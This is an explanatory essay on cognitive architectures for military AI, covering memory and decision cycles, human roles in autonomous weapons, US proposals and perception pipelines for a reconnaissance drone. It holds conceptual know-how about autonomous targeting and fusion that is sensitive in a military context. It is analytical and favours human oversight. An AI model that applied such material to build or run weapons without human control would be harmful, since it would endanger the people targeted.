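# Cognitive Architectures for Military AI: Perception, Reasoning, Action and Teaming with Humans

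## What a cognitive architecture is

A cognitive architecture is the set of memory systems, processes and interfaces in an artificial agent that stay the same while the agent's knowledge and tasks change. An agent here is a program that perceives its surroundings and acts on them to pursue a goal. Work on such architectures goes back to the late 1970s. Some researchers build them to explain how people think, and others to make machines behave capably. Armed forces have paid for both kinds of work since the 1990s, at first mostly to put believable pilots and soldiers into simulated battles.

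Langley, Laird and Rogers (2009), in *Cognitive architectures*, compare an architecture to a building's foundation, roof and rooms, as opposed to the furniture, which the owner can move or replace. An agent's beliefs, goals and know-how correspond to the furniture. Designers differ over how much to build into the architecture itself. Laird (2022), in *An Analysis and Comparison of ACT-R and Soar*, a study of two long-established architectures, makes a strict distinction in which learning can fill the memories but cannot add a module or change the connections between modules.

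A reconnaissance drone, for example, might have orders to watch a stretch of road and report military trucks. The orders, the map, the description of a truck and the rule about minimum height are all content. To look for a lifeboat instead, the ground crew would load different content and leave the architecture unchanged.

Demonstrations are harder to interpret than they look, because an agent's abilities may not match those of the architecture it runs on. *A Review of 40 Years in Cognitive Architecture Research* (Kotseruba and Tsotsos, 2016), which surveyed 84 of an estimated three hundred architectures, warns against confusing the two. An agent often shows only some of its architecture's theoretical abilities, and it may have others that were added ad hoc. For example, the Soar agent Rosie has a perceptual system, although Soar itself includes no real perceptual system for physical sensors.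 Many publications gave too little detail to separate an agent's abilities from its architecture's, so the review credited each architecture with everything its agents had done. A successful drone flight would likewise be evidence about the architecture combined with any knowledge the engineers wrote for that flight.

### Four memories

Working memory is the agent's current, changeable description of its situation and goals. For the drone, it might contain two trucks heading north, a battery at 40 per cent and the goal of keeping the road in view. *Introduction to the Soar Cognitive Architecture* (Laird, 2022) also places intermediate results, hypothetical states and buffers in working memory. Buffers are reserved slots through which working memory exchanges data with the sensors, the motors and the other memories.

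According to Laird, modules in both Soar and ACT-R share data only through working memory, apart from one direct link between perception and movement. If the camera detects a truck but that information never reaches working memory, it therefore cannot trigger any rule.

Behind working memory are three long-term stores:

- Semantic memory holds facts. The drone's might include the fact that a certain model of truck carries bridging equipment.
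- Episodic memory holds past experiences, such as a truck of that model stopping at the same river crossing yesterday morning.
- Procedural memory holds skills, usually as production rules, which are stored "if these conditions hold, then do or propose this" statements. One might read: if a watched vehicle leaves the road, propose a turn that keeps the camera on it.

Rules in procedural memory trigger retrieval from semantic and episodic memory. A rule places a cue, which is a partial description of the wanted item, in a buffer, and semantic or episodic memory returns a match. The drone cannot use the fact about bridging equipment unless a rule triggers its retrieval.

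Some architectures divide long-term knowledge differently. According to Langley and colleagues, Soar's designers kept all of it as rules for many years before adding separate stores for facts and episodes. Other architectures keep both in one "declarative" memory.

### One pass through the decision cycle

The decision cycle is the loop in which an agent takes in its situation, chooses one step and carries it out. Suppose one of the drone's two trucks turns off onto a farm track.

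Perception comes first. Camera software updates working memory to show that truck 2 is no longer on the road. Rules that match this new content add whatever follows from it, for instance that the truck will soon pass behind trees. In Laird's example, a robot has a rule that marks any object within 8 inches as close enough to pick up. Other rules can then test for the mark instead of repeating the measurement.

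The agent then has to choose, because several rules may match at once and propose different steps: follow truck 2, stay with truck 1, climb to see both, or radio the ground station. Other rules compare these proposals based on the goal and the battery level, and a fixed procedure selects one.

If it selects the climb, a command goes into the motor buffer, the motor module carries it out, and a status of busy, success or failure comes back into working memory. Many steps don't move the aircraft, since a step can also be a retrieval from memory or an addition to a running count of vehicles.

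The agent can also learn as it works. It can store a snapshot of the episode, save a new fact, or adjust a number that records how well climbing has worked in such situations. It can also condense a long chain of reasoning into a new production rule, so that it can answer at once the next time a truck leaves the road. Langley and colleagues describe all four kinds of learning in Soar, but an architecture can run well with learning switched off, as some of Soar's best-known military agents did.

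*Mapping Neural Theories of Consciousness onto the Common Model of Cognition* (2025) summarises the Common Model, an evolving statement of what researchers agree a humanlike architecture must contain. In the model, one cycle takes about 50 milliseconds in people. Under its sixteen assumptions, processing runs in parallel within and across modules, but behaviour is produced one step at a time. Planning has no module of its own and arises from a long sequence of cycles, such as the drone would need to work out its route home. The model is abstract and does not have to be implementable. It leaves out emotion and metacognition (reasoning about one's own reasoning) because researchers have not agreed on them. A drone designer is free to depart from the model, and the software does not have to run at a human pace.

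### Narrow learners and two misleading namesakes

Much of what is called military AI has a far simpler structure than a cognitive architecture. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) lists deep-learning models that pick out tanks, aircraft and soldiers in live sensor feeds, and a face-recognition system from Clearview AI, which claims to have compiled 10 billion images and has offered its services to Ukraine. These are narrow learners, which engineers train on data for one bounded task.

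An image classifier takes a picture and returns a label, such as "truck", usually with a score. It has no goals and no memory of the mission. Given a hundred frames of the same truck, it returns a hundred labels without linking them to a truck seen yesterday or to the order to watch the road. It may still be much better at spotting trucks than any hand-written rules. Kotseruba and Tsotsos judge that symbolic architectures, which apply if-then rules to explicit symbols, are strong at planning and reasoning but weaker at perception and at coping with a changing environment. Most architectures that appeared after 2000 are hybrids, which combine symbols with neural-network-style processing. In a hybrid drone, the classifier would add the trucks it detects to working memory.

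A collection of narrow learners is not necessarily an architecture. The US National Research Council's *Modeling Human and Organizational Behavior* (1998), a review of ways to simulate combatants, made this point about models of human faculties. It used the term "integrative architecture" for a framework in which the parts share common representations. A developer could put together separate models of seeing, remembering and moving with little thought to how they interact, but the result would not meet that definition. As Wood and colleagues describe it, Palantir's MetaConstellation, a present-day example, runs vision models, text analysis and user-defined alerts over pooled sensor data. On this description, human analysts still set the goals and choose what to do next.

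Researchers still disagree about which systems count as cognitive architectures. According to Kotseruba and Tsotsos, Laird excludes toolkits for building agents, but published surveys include some of them. Their own 2016 review covers projects whose developers call them cognitive, robotic or agent architectures and that have mechanisms for perception, attention, action selection, memory and learning. They left out deep learning because it offered no unified framework. Language-model agents, which combine large language models with memory, tools and a control loop, arrived after that review, and *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* (2023) includes them as cognitive architectures.

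Two other things have confusingly similar names. One is a software interface standard, which people may also call an architecture. It fixes the form of the messages that programs exchange. The National Research Council mentions one from the 1990s, the command and control simulation interface language, which provided the framework for messages between simulated aircrew in a model called SAMPLE. Such a standard specifies how one simulated pilot's message reaches another, but not how the receiving pilot chooses a next step, so a ten-line script in that pilot's place could comply just as well.

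A command structure is an arrangement of people, headquarters and communications through which a force passes information and orders. Calling it "cognitive" because its staff assess situations and make decisions doesn't give it a working memory or a decision cycle in the sense used here. The National Research Council covered command, control and communications structures in a separate chapter on the behaviour of whole units, with models of matters such as how fragile an organisation becomes under stress.

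### Modelling people and building machines

An architecture for modelling the human mind must reproduce human errors and delays. If people forget an instruction or take two seconds to answer, the model should too. An architecture built only to work doesn't need these limits, and its designers would prefer that it never forgot anything. ACT-R has leaned towards modelling and Soar towards capable agents, though researchers have used each for the other purpose. The National Research Council found both aims among people working on Soar. System builders wanted efficient problem solving, while psychologists wanted to understand behaviour by reproducing it.

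Military sponsors wanted both as well. Realistic simulated people came first, because the services relied heavily on simulation to train crews, rehearse missions, test tactics and decide which weapons to buy. Networked exercises, in which real crews sat in linked simulators, often had too few people to play every enemy and friendly unit, so software had to fill the gaps. Crews would get poor practice against a simulated enemy pilot who never missed a radar contact. On the practical side, the COGNET architecture supplied models of users for intelligent interfaces, as well as opponents for submarine warfare simulators. Other architectures, such as HOS and OMAR, helped engineers evaluate equipment and procedures.

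According to the National Research Council, simulated soldiers only had to produce outcomes that met observers' expectations. Explanations of how the behaviour came about might help in a review afterwards, but nobody needed them while the simulation ran. This standard is reasonable for a training exercise, but it is much too weak if the technology is reused in real vehicles that operate among people, because behaviour can look plausible to an observer and still be wrong.

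### From Newell to the 1998 review

Research on cognitive architectures owes most to Allen Newell, a computer scientist and psychologist at Carnegie Mellon University. In 1973 he complained that his colleagues were running small studies of one issue at a time, and he urged them to fit many findings into a single theory and then test that. In *Soar*, Laird, Newell and Rosenbloom (1986) set out the engineering goal of a foundation for a system capable of general intelligent behaviour. Their chapter *Symbolic Architectures for Cognition* explained the concept of an architecture as the fixed structure that frames all mental processing. *Anatomy of a Task* traces the idea of a "single set of mechanisms for all of cognitive behavior" back at least as far as Newell's 1990 book, *Unified Theories of Cognition*. A theory in this form is also a program, so it can act as a participant in a simulation.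 By 1995 a Soar system, TAC-Air-Soar, was playing fighter pilots in military training exercises.

Three years later, the National Research Council published the results of an 18-month study that the Pentagon's Defense Modeling and Simulation Office had requested. The panel reviewed 11 architectures and found none of them precisely right for military simulations. Soar had gone furthest, with agents that had flown simulated combat and reconnaissance missions in large exercises and had competed favourably with human pilots. But the agents did this without learning, using knowledge encoded beforehand, and the panel called them "very large expert systems". Langley and colleagues later described architectures as in some ways the opposite of expert systems, which are skilled only in a narrow field. The leading military success of the decade was therefore weak evidence for the breadth that architectures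 are supposed to provide. The panel's main complaint applied to the whole group: "The problem is that the architectures are not validated." Data supported many of the component models well, but few architectures had been validated as wholes, and their emergent properties were poorly understood. The panel wanted continued use of any architecture to depend on validation, with data from exercises and from simulations that included real people. It declined to recommend that the services adopt a single design.

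### In, on and out of the loop

Once such an agent leaves the simulator and carries a weapon, further terms describe the role left to the human operator. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) takes its definitions from Directive 3000.09, the US Department of Defense's policy on autonomy in weapon systems, which the department issued in 2012 and last updated in January 2023.

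With a human in the loop, the weapon engages only targets or specific groups of targets that a human operator has selected. The directive calls such weapons semi-autonomous, and they include some guided missiles that steer themselves to a target after launch. With a human on the loop, the weapon can select and engage targets itself, while a human operator monitors it and can halt the engagement. With a human out of the loop, the weapon, once activated, selects and engages targets without further intervention.

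These categories depend on who selects the target and who can stop the attack, and depend little on how sophisticated the machine is. An armed drone with an elaborate cognitive architecture could still have a human in the loop, and a much simpler device could operate without one. The directive does not cover unarmed platforms, so it does not apply to the drone that only monitors the road.

The US directive on autonomous weapons requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service explains that this need not mean manual control of the weapon and can cover broader decisions about how, when, where and why to use it. Even officials have misread the policy. *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, quotes a US colonel who said in 2021 that the policy required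 a human "within the decision cycle" to authorise an engagement.

The colonel's phrase also conflates two loops, the machine's own decision cycle and the process in which a person approves a target. The machine's cycle continues before and after that approval. A drone that cycled at the human rate of 50 milliseconds would complete 1,200 decision cycles in a minute, and no human operator could approve each one. A commentary in War on the Rocks proposes dropping the "loop" wording for autonomous weapons, on the grounds that it falsely implies continuous human oversight.

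## The proposals to build military AI this way, and the arguments against them

Since the National Research Council's 1998 review, the US Air Force, the Navy, individual scholars and DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, have each proposed or funded cognitive architectures for military AI. The designs differ considerably, but the arguments for them are more alike, and are more convincing as criticism of narrow learning systems than as support for any particular replacement.

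### The Air Force proposal

The most detailed proposal, *Autonomous Horizons* (Zacharias, Rogers and colleagues, 2019), came from the office of the Air Force's chief scientist, a post Greg Zacharias held from 2015 to 2018. It describes how the service's future autonomous systems should behave and how engineers might build them. Its recommendations are advice and do not necessarily represent the Air Force's views.

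The authors thought earlier attempts to define autonomy had met with little success, so they described the behaviour they wanted under three headings: proficiency, trust and flexibility. A proficient system senses its surroundings, assesses them, decides and acts in a closed loop, which they call situated agency. It switches between quick rules and slower planning depending on the problem, and it improves with experience. It also works with other machines in groups whose joint behaviour may go beyond what the designers of a single machine intended.

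That last property is in some tension with the need for people to trust the machine. The paper argues that a trustworthy machine should, if possible, approach a problem as a competent person would, and should always show how it reached its answer. The paper also recommends that the machine monitor its own faults and its surroundings, communicate in ways that come naturally to people, and train with its human partners before a mission.

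Flexibility covers tasks, roles and methods. A drone might switch from reconnaissance to jamming, act as a subordinate in one situation and a supervisor in another, or change how it solves a problem. The paper's example of changing roles is the F-16's Auto Ground Collision Avoidance System, which warns a pilot who is about to hit the ground and takes control if the pilot doesn't respond. It becomes subordinate again once the pilot takes back control. This is an odd example for the paper's purpose, because the system does one job and doesn't need a general architecture to do it.

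Recommendation 2a is that the Air Force develop one or more common architectures with, at a minimum, sensory abilities to pick up what matters in the environment, cognitive abilities to assess, plan and decide, and motor abilities to act. These architectures should also include memory and learning, support work with human teammates, and allow engineers to extend and reuse them.

The argument for a common architecture was that several research communities were working on the same problem in different vocabularies. Roboticists, cyberneticists, psychologists, neuroscientists and two schools of AI researchers seldom drew on each other's work, and the Pentagon kept paying for one-off prototypes that never reached service. On this view, a key measure of an architecture's usefulness is how well it connects those communities. Research managers could learn something from that measure, but a commander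 couldn't use it to judge whether a drone works.

Zacharias and colleagues thought existing cognitive architectures were the best starting point. They reasoned that an architecture that describes human performance accurately enough should also guide the design of machines that perform as well as people, and that a machine that works in a familiar way should be easier to trust. The first step is weak because an accurate model of a person includes human lapses, so an engineer still has to decide which parts of it to copy.

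Recommendation 2a is deliberately neutral between symbolic and subsymbolic processing. Symbolic processing works on explicit items such as "truck 2 has left the road", while subsymbolic processing spreads the same information across the numerical weights of a neural network. Either could perform any function in the architecture, so designers can settle the functions first and swap in better technology later. A chain of neural networks, one for each function, could also meet the recommendation if it had memory, learning and a link to its human partners. The recommendation therefore favours integration without favouring hand-written knowledge over learned models.

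The book's fifth chapter gives an example framework, which can be illustrated with the reconnaissance drone. Sensors and databases feed a fusion block, which combines data such as camera and radar readings into one picture. A middle layer for situation assessment and decision-making processes the picture in stages, each passing its output to the next. The last stage drives the effectors, the parts that act on the outside world, and their actions change what the sensors pick up next. The middle layer can also send requests back, for instance to re-aim the camera or search the database for an earlier sighting.

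A human-computer interface connects people to the fused data and to every stage of assessment and decision, so an operator could check how the drone had interpreted the scene as well as what it chose to do. A learning layer adjusts the stages over time. Below that, a store of domain knowledge holds mission facts, procedures and models of the aircraft, and a set of algorithms and software tools supports everything above.

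Zacharias and colleagues acknowledged the gaps in the framework. It has no explicit control of processing, so it doesn't specify which function runs when, and it has no account of where goals come from. It also leaves out fast intuitive judgement, emotion and any deep ability to converse. The missing control is the most serious gap, because in an architecture such as Soar the decision cycle controls processing. The framework is therefore an outline that a team would have to turn into an architecture.

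They also recommended only more research on how to test such systems, because the systems' behaviour and operating conditions would keep changing. This left the National Research Council's complaint about validation unanswered.

Cognitive architectures remained a small part of Pentagon planning. *Cognitive Autonomy*, a set of U.S. Department of Defense briefing slides on resilient AI, includes a roadmap that pairs adjustable sensors with a "cognitive architecture" for matching them to the mission. The roadmap devotes at least as much space to distributed machine learning and to coordinating many separate AI models.

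### What DARPA and the Navy paid for

DARPA had already funded a more concrete design under a programme called Architectures for Cognitive Information Processing. A team led by Lockheed Martin, with members from several universities and the company Soar Technology, worked on it from September 2004 to October 2007. Lockheed Martin's *The Design of a Polymorphous Cognitive Agent Architecture (PCAA)* (2008) describes three kinds of processing. "Macro cognition" reasons over symbols using stored knowledge. "Proto cognition" finds patterns in data without symbols, much as perception does. "Micro cognition" sits between them and draws on past experience. The team also designed computer hardware to speed up all three.

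In one worked example, a drone visits seven targets while avoiding a threat. Proto cognition sorts the targets into clusters. Micro cognition then looks for a stored route that links the clusters, finds none, and passes the problem to macro cognition, which works out a new route. Micro cognition stores that route for reuse. The components then fill in the path inside each cluster, using stored routes where they exist and new reasoning where they don't.

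Lockheed Martin had limited evidence for its claim of clear performance improvements over conventional computing. The team tested what it called "much-simplified" versions of drone planning and intelligence analysis on a loosely integrated prototype, and described its findings as early. Its route-planning tests measured execution time, which matters for a drone but has little bearing on how the architecture would handle unexpected situations. The project produced a design, a prototype and proposals for follow-up research.

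DARPA's Biologically Inspired Cognitive Architectures programme, from the same decade, was inspired by the brain. A research society with almost the same name later put a comparative table of architectures online, which Zacharias and colleagues highlighted in 2019.

The Navy's commitment lasted longer. The Office of Naval Research's *Hybrid Neurocognitive Architectures for Human Systems Design*, a fact sheet archived online in 2016, describes more than 20 years of investment by the office in cognitive architectures. "Neurocognitive" here means findings from neuroscience and psychology constrain the software. The stated aim was to build autonomous systems that could reason about their actions against an adversary in a changing battle.

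The Office of Naval Research's fact sheet lists a different kind of success, which depends on modelling people. Architectures contributed to tutoring software in schools linked to the Department of Defense, and models of naval personnel helped designers try out new displays cheaply. The fact sheet describes the autonomous fighting systems as future developments. Its list of unsolved problems includes combining neural and symbolic processing, joining reactive and deliberative control, and managing large episodic memories. An autonomous vehicle would probably need all three.

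### Proposals of 2025 and 2026

James Giordano, who directs a centre for future warfare at the US National Defense University, wants military AI to work more like biological neural networks. In *Beyond Mechanistic Control*, Giordano (2025) contrasts this "neuromorphic" approach with systems that go from input to output along a fixed path. He gives the example of an unmanned vehicle that has to identify and engage a target. A fixed-path system might look for preset visual features, while a neuromorphic one would also weigh intercepted communications, the target's behaviour, the surroundings and the mission, and adjust those weights with experience.

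He expects fewer false alarms from such a system but reports no trial. He does not specify memories or a decision cycle, so he shares the other authors' complaint more than their design. He recommends starting with intelligence analysis and decision support, with human operators keeping final authority.

Norlander (2026), writing from institutions in Abu Dhabi and Stockholm, goes further in *Cognitive Superiority*, urging governments to treat cognitive architecture as strategic infrastructure for a whole force. He lists eight functions the architecture needs: perception, attention, action selection, memory, learning, reasoning, prediction and metacognition. In his scheme, machines can control and carry out tasks, but only humans can command.

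Norlander's main argument uses the law of requisite variety, which the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby published in 1956. Under this law, a regulator needs at least as much internal variety as the thing it regulates. A controller with three responses, for example, can't cope with ten disturbances that each need a different response. Norlander concludes that systems that coordinate their parts by a fixed script must fail in war, and that only cognitive systems, which keep revising their world models, have enough variety.

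The law supports only part of this, because it rules out any controller with too few responses, whatever its design. A cognitive architecture with a small set of production rules could easily have too few, whereas a large neural network has an enormous number of internal states. The paper is conceptual and describes no experiment that would compare the two designs.

### Four premises

Most of these proposals depend on some mix of four premises: war offers little representative data, narrow learning systems fail outside their training conditions, explicit goals and knowledge help in new situations, and explicit reasoning is easier to inspect.

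Data is scarce, at least for the events that matter most. Vincent Carchidi, an American defence analyst who has written on this subject since 2022, cites a 2017 observation by the researcher Elsa Kania in Defense One's *Don’t Neglect ‘Small-Data’ AI*. Kania wrote that operational data could be hard to obtain or missing, and that even a full dataset on one's own forces was a challenge. In the American debate, China supposedly has an advantage over the United States because it collects so much data. Carchidi responds that this advantage holds only if AI has to depend on huge datasets.

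Forecast International's *Where Is Artificial Intelligence in Defense Heading?* (2025) gives a hypothetical case in which a missile defence system must identify a launch from its heat signature within three minutes, but few recordings of such launches exist. Engineers could train a neural network on those recordings, extract rules from it, consolidate them, and use them to guide further training. This is a form of neuro-symbolic AI, which combines neural networks with logic or rules.

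A shortage of data also makes rthe work of rule-writers harder, because an engineer who has never seen a new missile's launch will struggle to write a good rule for recognising it. Machine learning developers can address the shortage with transfer learning, in which they train a model on a large general dataset and then retrain it slightly on a small specialised one. Carchidi recommends this method as a near-term step. The shortage is a reason to use methods that need less data, but a cognitive architecture is only one possible source of them.

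The sources agree that narrow learners are brittle but disagree about which systems are brittle. The U.S. Department of Defense slides stress the limits of deep learning, along with attacks that poison training data or manipulate a model's decisions. Norlander predicts that deterministic, rule-based systems will fail catastrophically. Forecast International lists unreliability and poor adaptation to novelty as weaknesses of both symbolic AI and machine learning. If both approaches are brittle, the brittleness of one is not an argument for the other. Their shared weakness may be an argument for combining them, provided the combination doesn't simply inherit the faults of both.

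The premise about goals has a clear mechanism, because an agent with an explicit goal can search its knowledge for another step that serves it. If the drone's two trucks stop under trees, an agent with the goal of keeping them in view can find a step such as a lower pass or a request to a second aircraft, whereas a classifier can only stop reporting trucks. The Lockheed Martin system could do this on a small scale, working out a route when it had none stored.

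But in that example the engineers had already described everything that could appear on the map. A harder test would be a kind of threat the system has no symbol for. Norlander claims that cognitive systems respond to such a threat by revising their categories, but he doesn't demonstrate this. The advantage is therefore plausible for new combinations of familiar things but unproven for new kinds of things.

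The best argument for a symbolic architecture is that people can inspect its decisions. It can record what was in working memory, which production rules matched, and which proposal it selected. After a bad flight, an investigator could use this record to find out why the drone climbed. This advantage shrinks as rules accumulate, including those the system learns. It may disappear where a neural network supplies the symbols, because the record will show that "truck 2" triggered a rule but not why the camera software classified the object as a truck. The Air Force framework allows neural networks anywhere, so following it would not guarantee a readable record.

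Giordano concedes that his own approach makes AI harder to check. A brain-like system might make a sound tactical decision in a way that nobody could reconstruct, and because it keeps learning, a check on one day might not predict its later behaviour. Human-like thinking can also be hard to inspect. Zacharias and colleagues point out that people's thinking becomes more unconscious as they gain expertise, and that their own accounts of it can be wrong. A machine that solved problems like an expert might be as hard to question as the expert.

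### Objections and replies

The oldest objection is that writing knowledge by hand takes a lot of work. According to a Small Wars Journal discussion of the two classes of AI, developers of symbolic systems must build an ontology, a formal description of the things in a domain and how they relate, and then write rules that use it. Both steps require a close study of the work the system will do. For the drone, someone would have to define convoys, farm tracks and tree cover before writing any rules about them, and revise the definitions when the enemy changed its habits. The simulated pilots of TacAir-Soar also depended on such work.

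Supporters reply that a common architecture would spread the cost. If the Air Force wrote a planning module once, engineers could reuse it on other aircraft. The system could also learn some of its knowledge. Zacharias and colleagues trace research on moving rules into and out of neural networks back to a 1995 survey. Reuse would help most with general functions such as route planning, and less with facts about a new enemy or theatre, which go out of date.

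The record of past programmes is a second reason for doubt. Lockheed Martin's architecture ended as a prototype on simplified problems, and the Navy's clearest successes were in tutoring and display design. Forecast International counts DARPA's Strategic Computing Initiative of the 1980s among the efforts that led researchers to rethink their course, after machines failed to match people's flexibility in new situations. This record does not prove that the approach cannot work, since research programmes end for many reasons, including budgets, but a sponsor could reasonably ask what has changed before funding another.

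Neural networks offer a partial answer, because they too had a poor record for a long time before they improved. Zacharias and colleagues recount that in speech recognition, networks with a single hidden layer once performed too poorly to displace the established methods. Researchers lacked the hardware and training algorithms for larger networks, and performance improved sharply once they had both, along with much more data. But in diagnosing the problems of autonomous systems, Zacharias and colleagues stress poor communication between research communities and the lack of a common framework, neither of which faster computers will fix.

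The third objection has become stronger as AI has improved. In 2019 Zacharias and colleagues could fairly describe the AI applications of the day as very narrowly focused, citing image classification, financial prediction and games. In 2026 a single language model can write software, draft plans and summarise reports without separate training for each job, so an argument against models that can do only one thing does not apply to it.

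The armed forces have adopted such models quickly. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) reports that US Central Command used Claude, Anthropic's general-purpose model, through Palantir's Maven Smart System during Operation Epic Fury. In September 2026 a senior Pentagon official said that up to 2 million people a week were using the department's GenAI.mil platform, compared with perhaps 80,000 AI users across the department before its launch (MeriTalk, *Pentagon Official*). These figures don't show how often the models are right, or how they behave when an enemy tries to mislead them.

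At least one reported failure was serious. The Western Journal's *'More Dangerous Than Nuclear Weapons'*, a news story built around an interview with the head of a company that sells smaller military models, describes an AI-assisted intelligence report from spring 2026. The report wrongly flagged a Chinese ship as carrying parts for nuclear weapons, and US forces nearly boarded it. Justin Lynch of the Special Competitive Studies Project told the reporter that an analyst had apparently used a chatbot not designed for targeting. The incident is a warning against using a general model without proper checks, but it doesn't provide an error rate or show that a cognitive architecture would have done better with the same evidence.

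Craig Martell, Lockheed Martin's chief technology officer and previously the Pentagon's first chief digital and AI officer, told Axios (2026) in March, "I don't believe statistics at scale is going to get us to cognitive machines." His experience gives the remark some weight, but it is a statement of belief, and he didn't recommend cognitive architectures. He argued for human-machine teams in which people train with a system, learn its errors and limits, and then accept responsibility for choosing to use it. That advice would hold even if larger models did produce cognitive machines.

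Carchidi gives a fuller reply. In *What if Machine Learning Is Less Than It Seems?* (The National Interest, 2022), he warned that disappointment with machine learning could bring an "AI winter", a collapse in confidence and private funding. He wanted the Pentagon to keep using machine learning widely but also support some less popular approaches as insurance. He later added that commercial laboratories have their own priorities and leave some military needs unmet. In *Intelligent Partnership in War* (Forecast International, 2025), he cites DARPA's Assured Neuro Symbolic Learning and Reasoning programme as a sign that the agency does not consider the question settled. His policy paper, *American AI Leadership Should Not Be Defined By Machine Learning*, proposes a national research institute for neuro-symbolic AI.

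The winter had not come by late 2026, but the insurance argument holds even if a winter is unlikely, provided there is a reasonable chance that commercial models will stay unreliable in some military uses and the alternatives are modestly priced. His technical claims are less certain now, because he made them about earlier models and they would need to be tested again on current ones. Forecast International reports that he gave neuro-symbolic AI only a "tentative vote", with years of foundational work still to do.

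Even if he is right, neuro-symbolic AI and cognitive architecture are different things. His missile detector could combine a neural network with rules and still have no goals of its own, episodic memory or decision cycle. Carchidi (2025) comes closer to the architects' position in an interview about military education, *The Evolution of How We Interpret (and Misinterpret) AI*. He observes that humans are the only available example of fully autonomous behaviour, so people who work on autonomous systems should study them. The human example shows that a humanlike design can work, without ruling out other designs.

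General models also fit into the Air Force proposal more easily than one might expect from the argument between the two camps. A team could follow Recommendation 2a and use a language model for assessment and planning, with separate components for memory, sensing and movement. The team would still have to decide what the model may change, what information it must retain between steps, and which component can stop it.

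## How the agent perceives: from sensor data to a description of the situation

A production rule can test whether truck 2 is on the road, but a camera supplies only a grid of brightness values. Separate detection and tracking software usually labels objects in the images, follows them over time, and passes its results to the architecture. The rules have no access to the images, so a wrong label in working memory can look exactly like a correct one.

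### One contact, from camera to world model

A contact is something a sensor has registered but nobody has identified yet. Suppose the reconnaissance drone's camera picks up a warm shape on the road, and a radar on another aircraft covers the same stretch.

Detection software scores each patch of the image and reports a contact wherever the score passes a threshold. With a lower threshold, the software detects more faint vehicles but also mistakes more sun-warmed rocks for vehicles. The right setting depends on whether a missed vehicle or a false alarm would do more harm.

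A tracker then links detections over time. It predicts where the contact should be in the next frame, looks for a detection nearby and corrects its estimate. If a truck passes behind trees, the tracker keeps predicting its position, with growing uncertainty. If two trucks cross behind the same trees, the tracker may swap their identities, and the agent then attributes what it had recorded about each truck to the other.

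Fusion combines data from different sensors. If a camera's estimate of a vehicle's position has a typical error of 30 metres and a radar's has 10 metres, a standard method weights each estimate by the inverse of its squared error. This gives the radar nine times the camera's weight and a combined error of about 9.5 metres. The camera barely improves the position estimate, but it adds the vehicle's shape. The calculation assumes that both sensors saw the same vehicle. If they saw different ones, it produces a position between the two, where there may be no vehicle.

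A classifier adds a label and a score, and the agent records the result in its world model, which is its stored estimate of the objects, places and events around it. A useful entry includes the position and its error, the label and its probability, the sensors involved and the time. Without the time, the agent cannot tell how outdated the position is, and a truck travelling at 60 kilometres an hour moves a kilometre every minute.

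### Fusion levels and situation awareness

Military engineers often describe this chain with a model from the 1980s by the Joint Directors of Laboratories, a US defence research group. Its definitions have changed since, but a common version has levels 0 to 4.

Mica Endsley, a human factors engineer who later became the Air Force's chief scientist, published a well-known model of situation awareness in 1995. Its three levels are perceiving the relevant elements of a situation, comprehending what they mean, and projecting what they will do next. Endsley was describing what a person knows, but her model corresponds fairly well to the fusion model, which describes what a system computes.

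| Fusion level | Example from the drone | Component | Endsley's level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: signals | Pixels become a warm shape | Detection software | Comes before perceiving |
| 1: objects | The shape becomes track 2, a truck heading north | Tracker and classifier | Perceiving |
| 2: situation | Three evenly spaced trucks become a convoy | Production rules and semantic memory | Comprehending |
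| 3: impact | The convoy will reach the river in 20 minutes | Rules or a simulation that predict ahead | Projecting |
| 4: refinement | The camera turns to check the last truck | Decision cycle and motor buffer | No direct equivalent |

Zacharias and colleagues apply the stages of situation awareness to autonomous systems as well as people. A cognitive architecture does most of its work at levels 2 and 3, and at level 4 it can direct the sensors to collect more data.

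Understanding a situation depends as much on the relations between objects as on the objects themselves. A convoy, for example, is a group of vehicles that keep roughly the same order and spacing over time. *From Pixel to Percept* (Khemlani, 2026), a chapter from the US Naval Research Laboratory, is about tracking fixed and changing spatial relations in surveillance video, where there is often more footage than human analysts can handle.

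The agent also has to work out which surprises matter. A truck that stops for fuel departs from the expected pattern as much as one that stops to unload bridging equipment. In *Problem recognition, explanation and goal formulation*, Kondrakunta, Gogineni and colleagues distinguish harmless anomalies from real problems for the agent. They use two examples, one of them mine clearance, to compare a standard planning agent, an agent that detects anomalies and an agent that recognises problems, and report that the agents' results differ.

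### Grounding, and how a probability becomes a flat fact

Grounding means linking a symbol such as "truck" to the sensor data that justify it. A robot needs grounding, but an agent that has only worked in simulation may never have needed it, because a simulator can give the agent the correct label for every object.

The standard version of ACT-R was built around psychology experiments on a computer, and it treats the screen as the whole visible world. *ACT-R/E* (Trafton, Hiatt and colleagues, 2013) describes the Naval Research Laboratory's version for robots. This version directs attention to objects instead of screen coordinates, and it adds modules for navigating by landmarks and for handling nearby objects. It also notifies the visual system before the robot's eyes, head or torso move, so that the robot can tell its own motion from an object's.

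ACT-R/E still relies on external vision systems, and its designers set no limit on which ones or how many it can use. When the robot attends to something those systems have detected, the architecture automatically binds the percept to its symbol. In standard ACT-R, a modeller had to write production rules to do this. Automatic binding saves the modeller work, but if the vision software misidentifies what it detects, ACT-R/E will automatically bind the percept to the wrong symbol.

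ACT-R attaches a number, called activation, to each stored memory. Activation estimates the odds that the agent will need the memory in the current context, not the odds that the memory is true, so a false belief that the agent uses often would have high activation.

The connection between a learned detector and a symbolic reasoner is weak because the two use different kinds of information. A classifier returns a score, while a typical production rule checks whether a fact is present. The code connecting them may turn every score above a threshold into the same fact, "military truck, confirmed".

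Suppose the drone checks 10,000 vehicles, of which 2 per cent, or 200, are the military trucks it wants. Its detector has 95 per cent sensitivity, so it flags 190 of them and misses 10. It also has a 5 per cent false-alarm rate, so it flags 490 of the other 9,800 vehicles. That makes 680 alarms, of which 190 are right, or about 28 per cent. Bayes' rule gives the same answer:

P(truck given alarm) = (0.95 × 0.02) ÷ (0.95 × 0.02 + 0.05 × 0.98) ≈ 0.28

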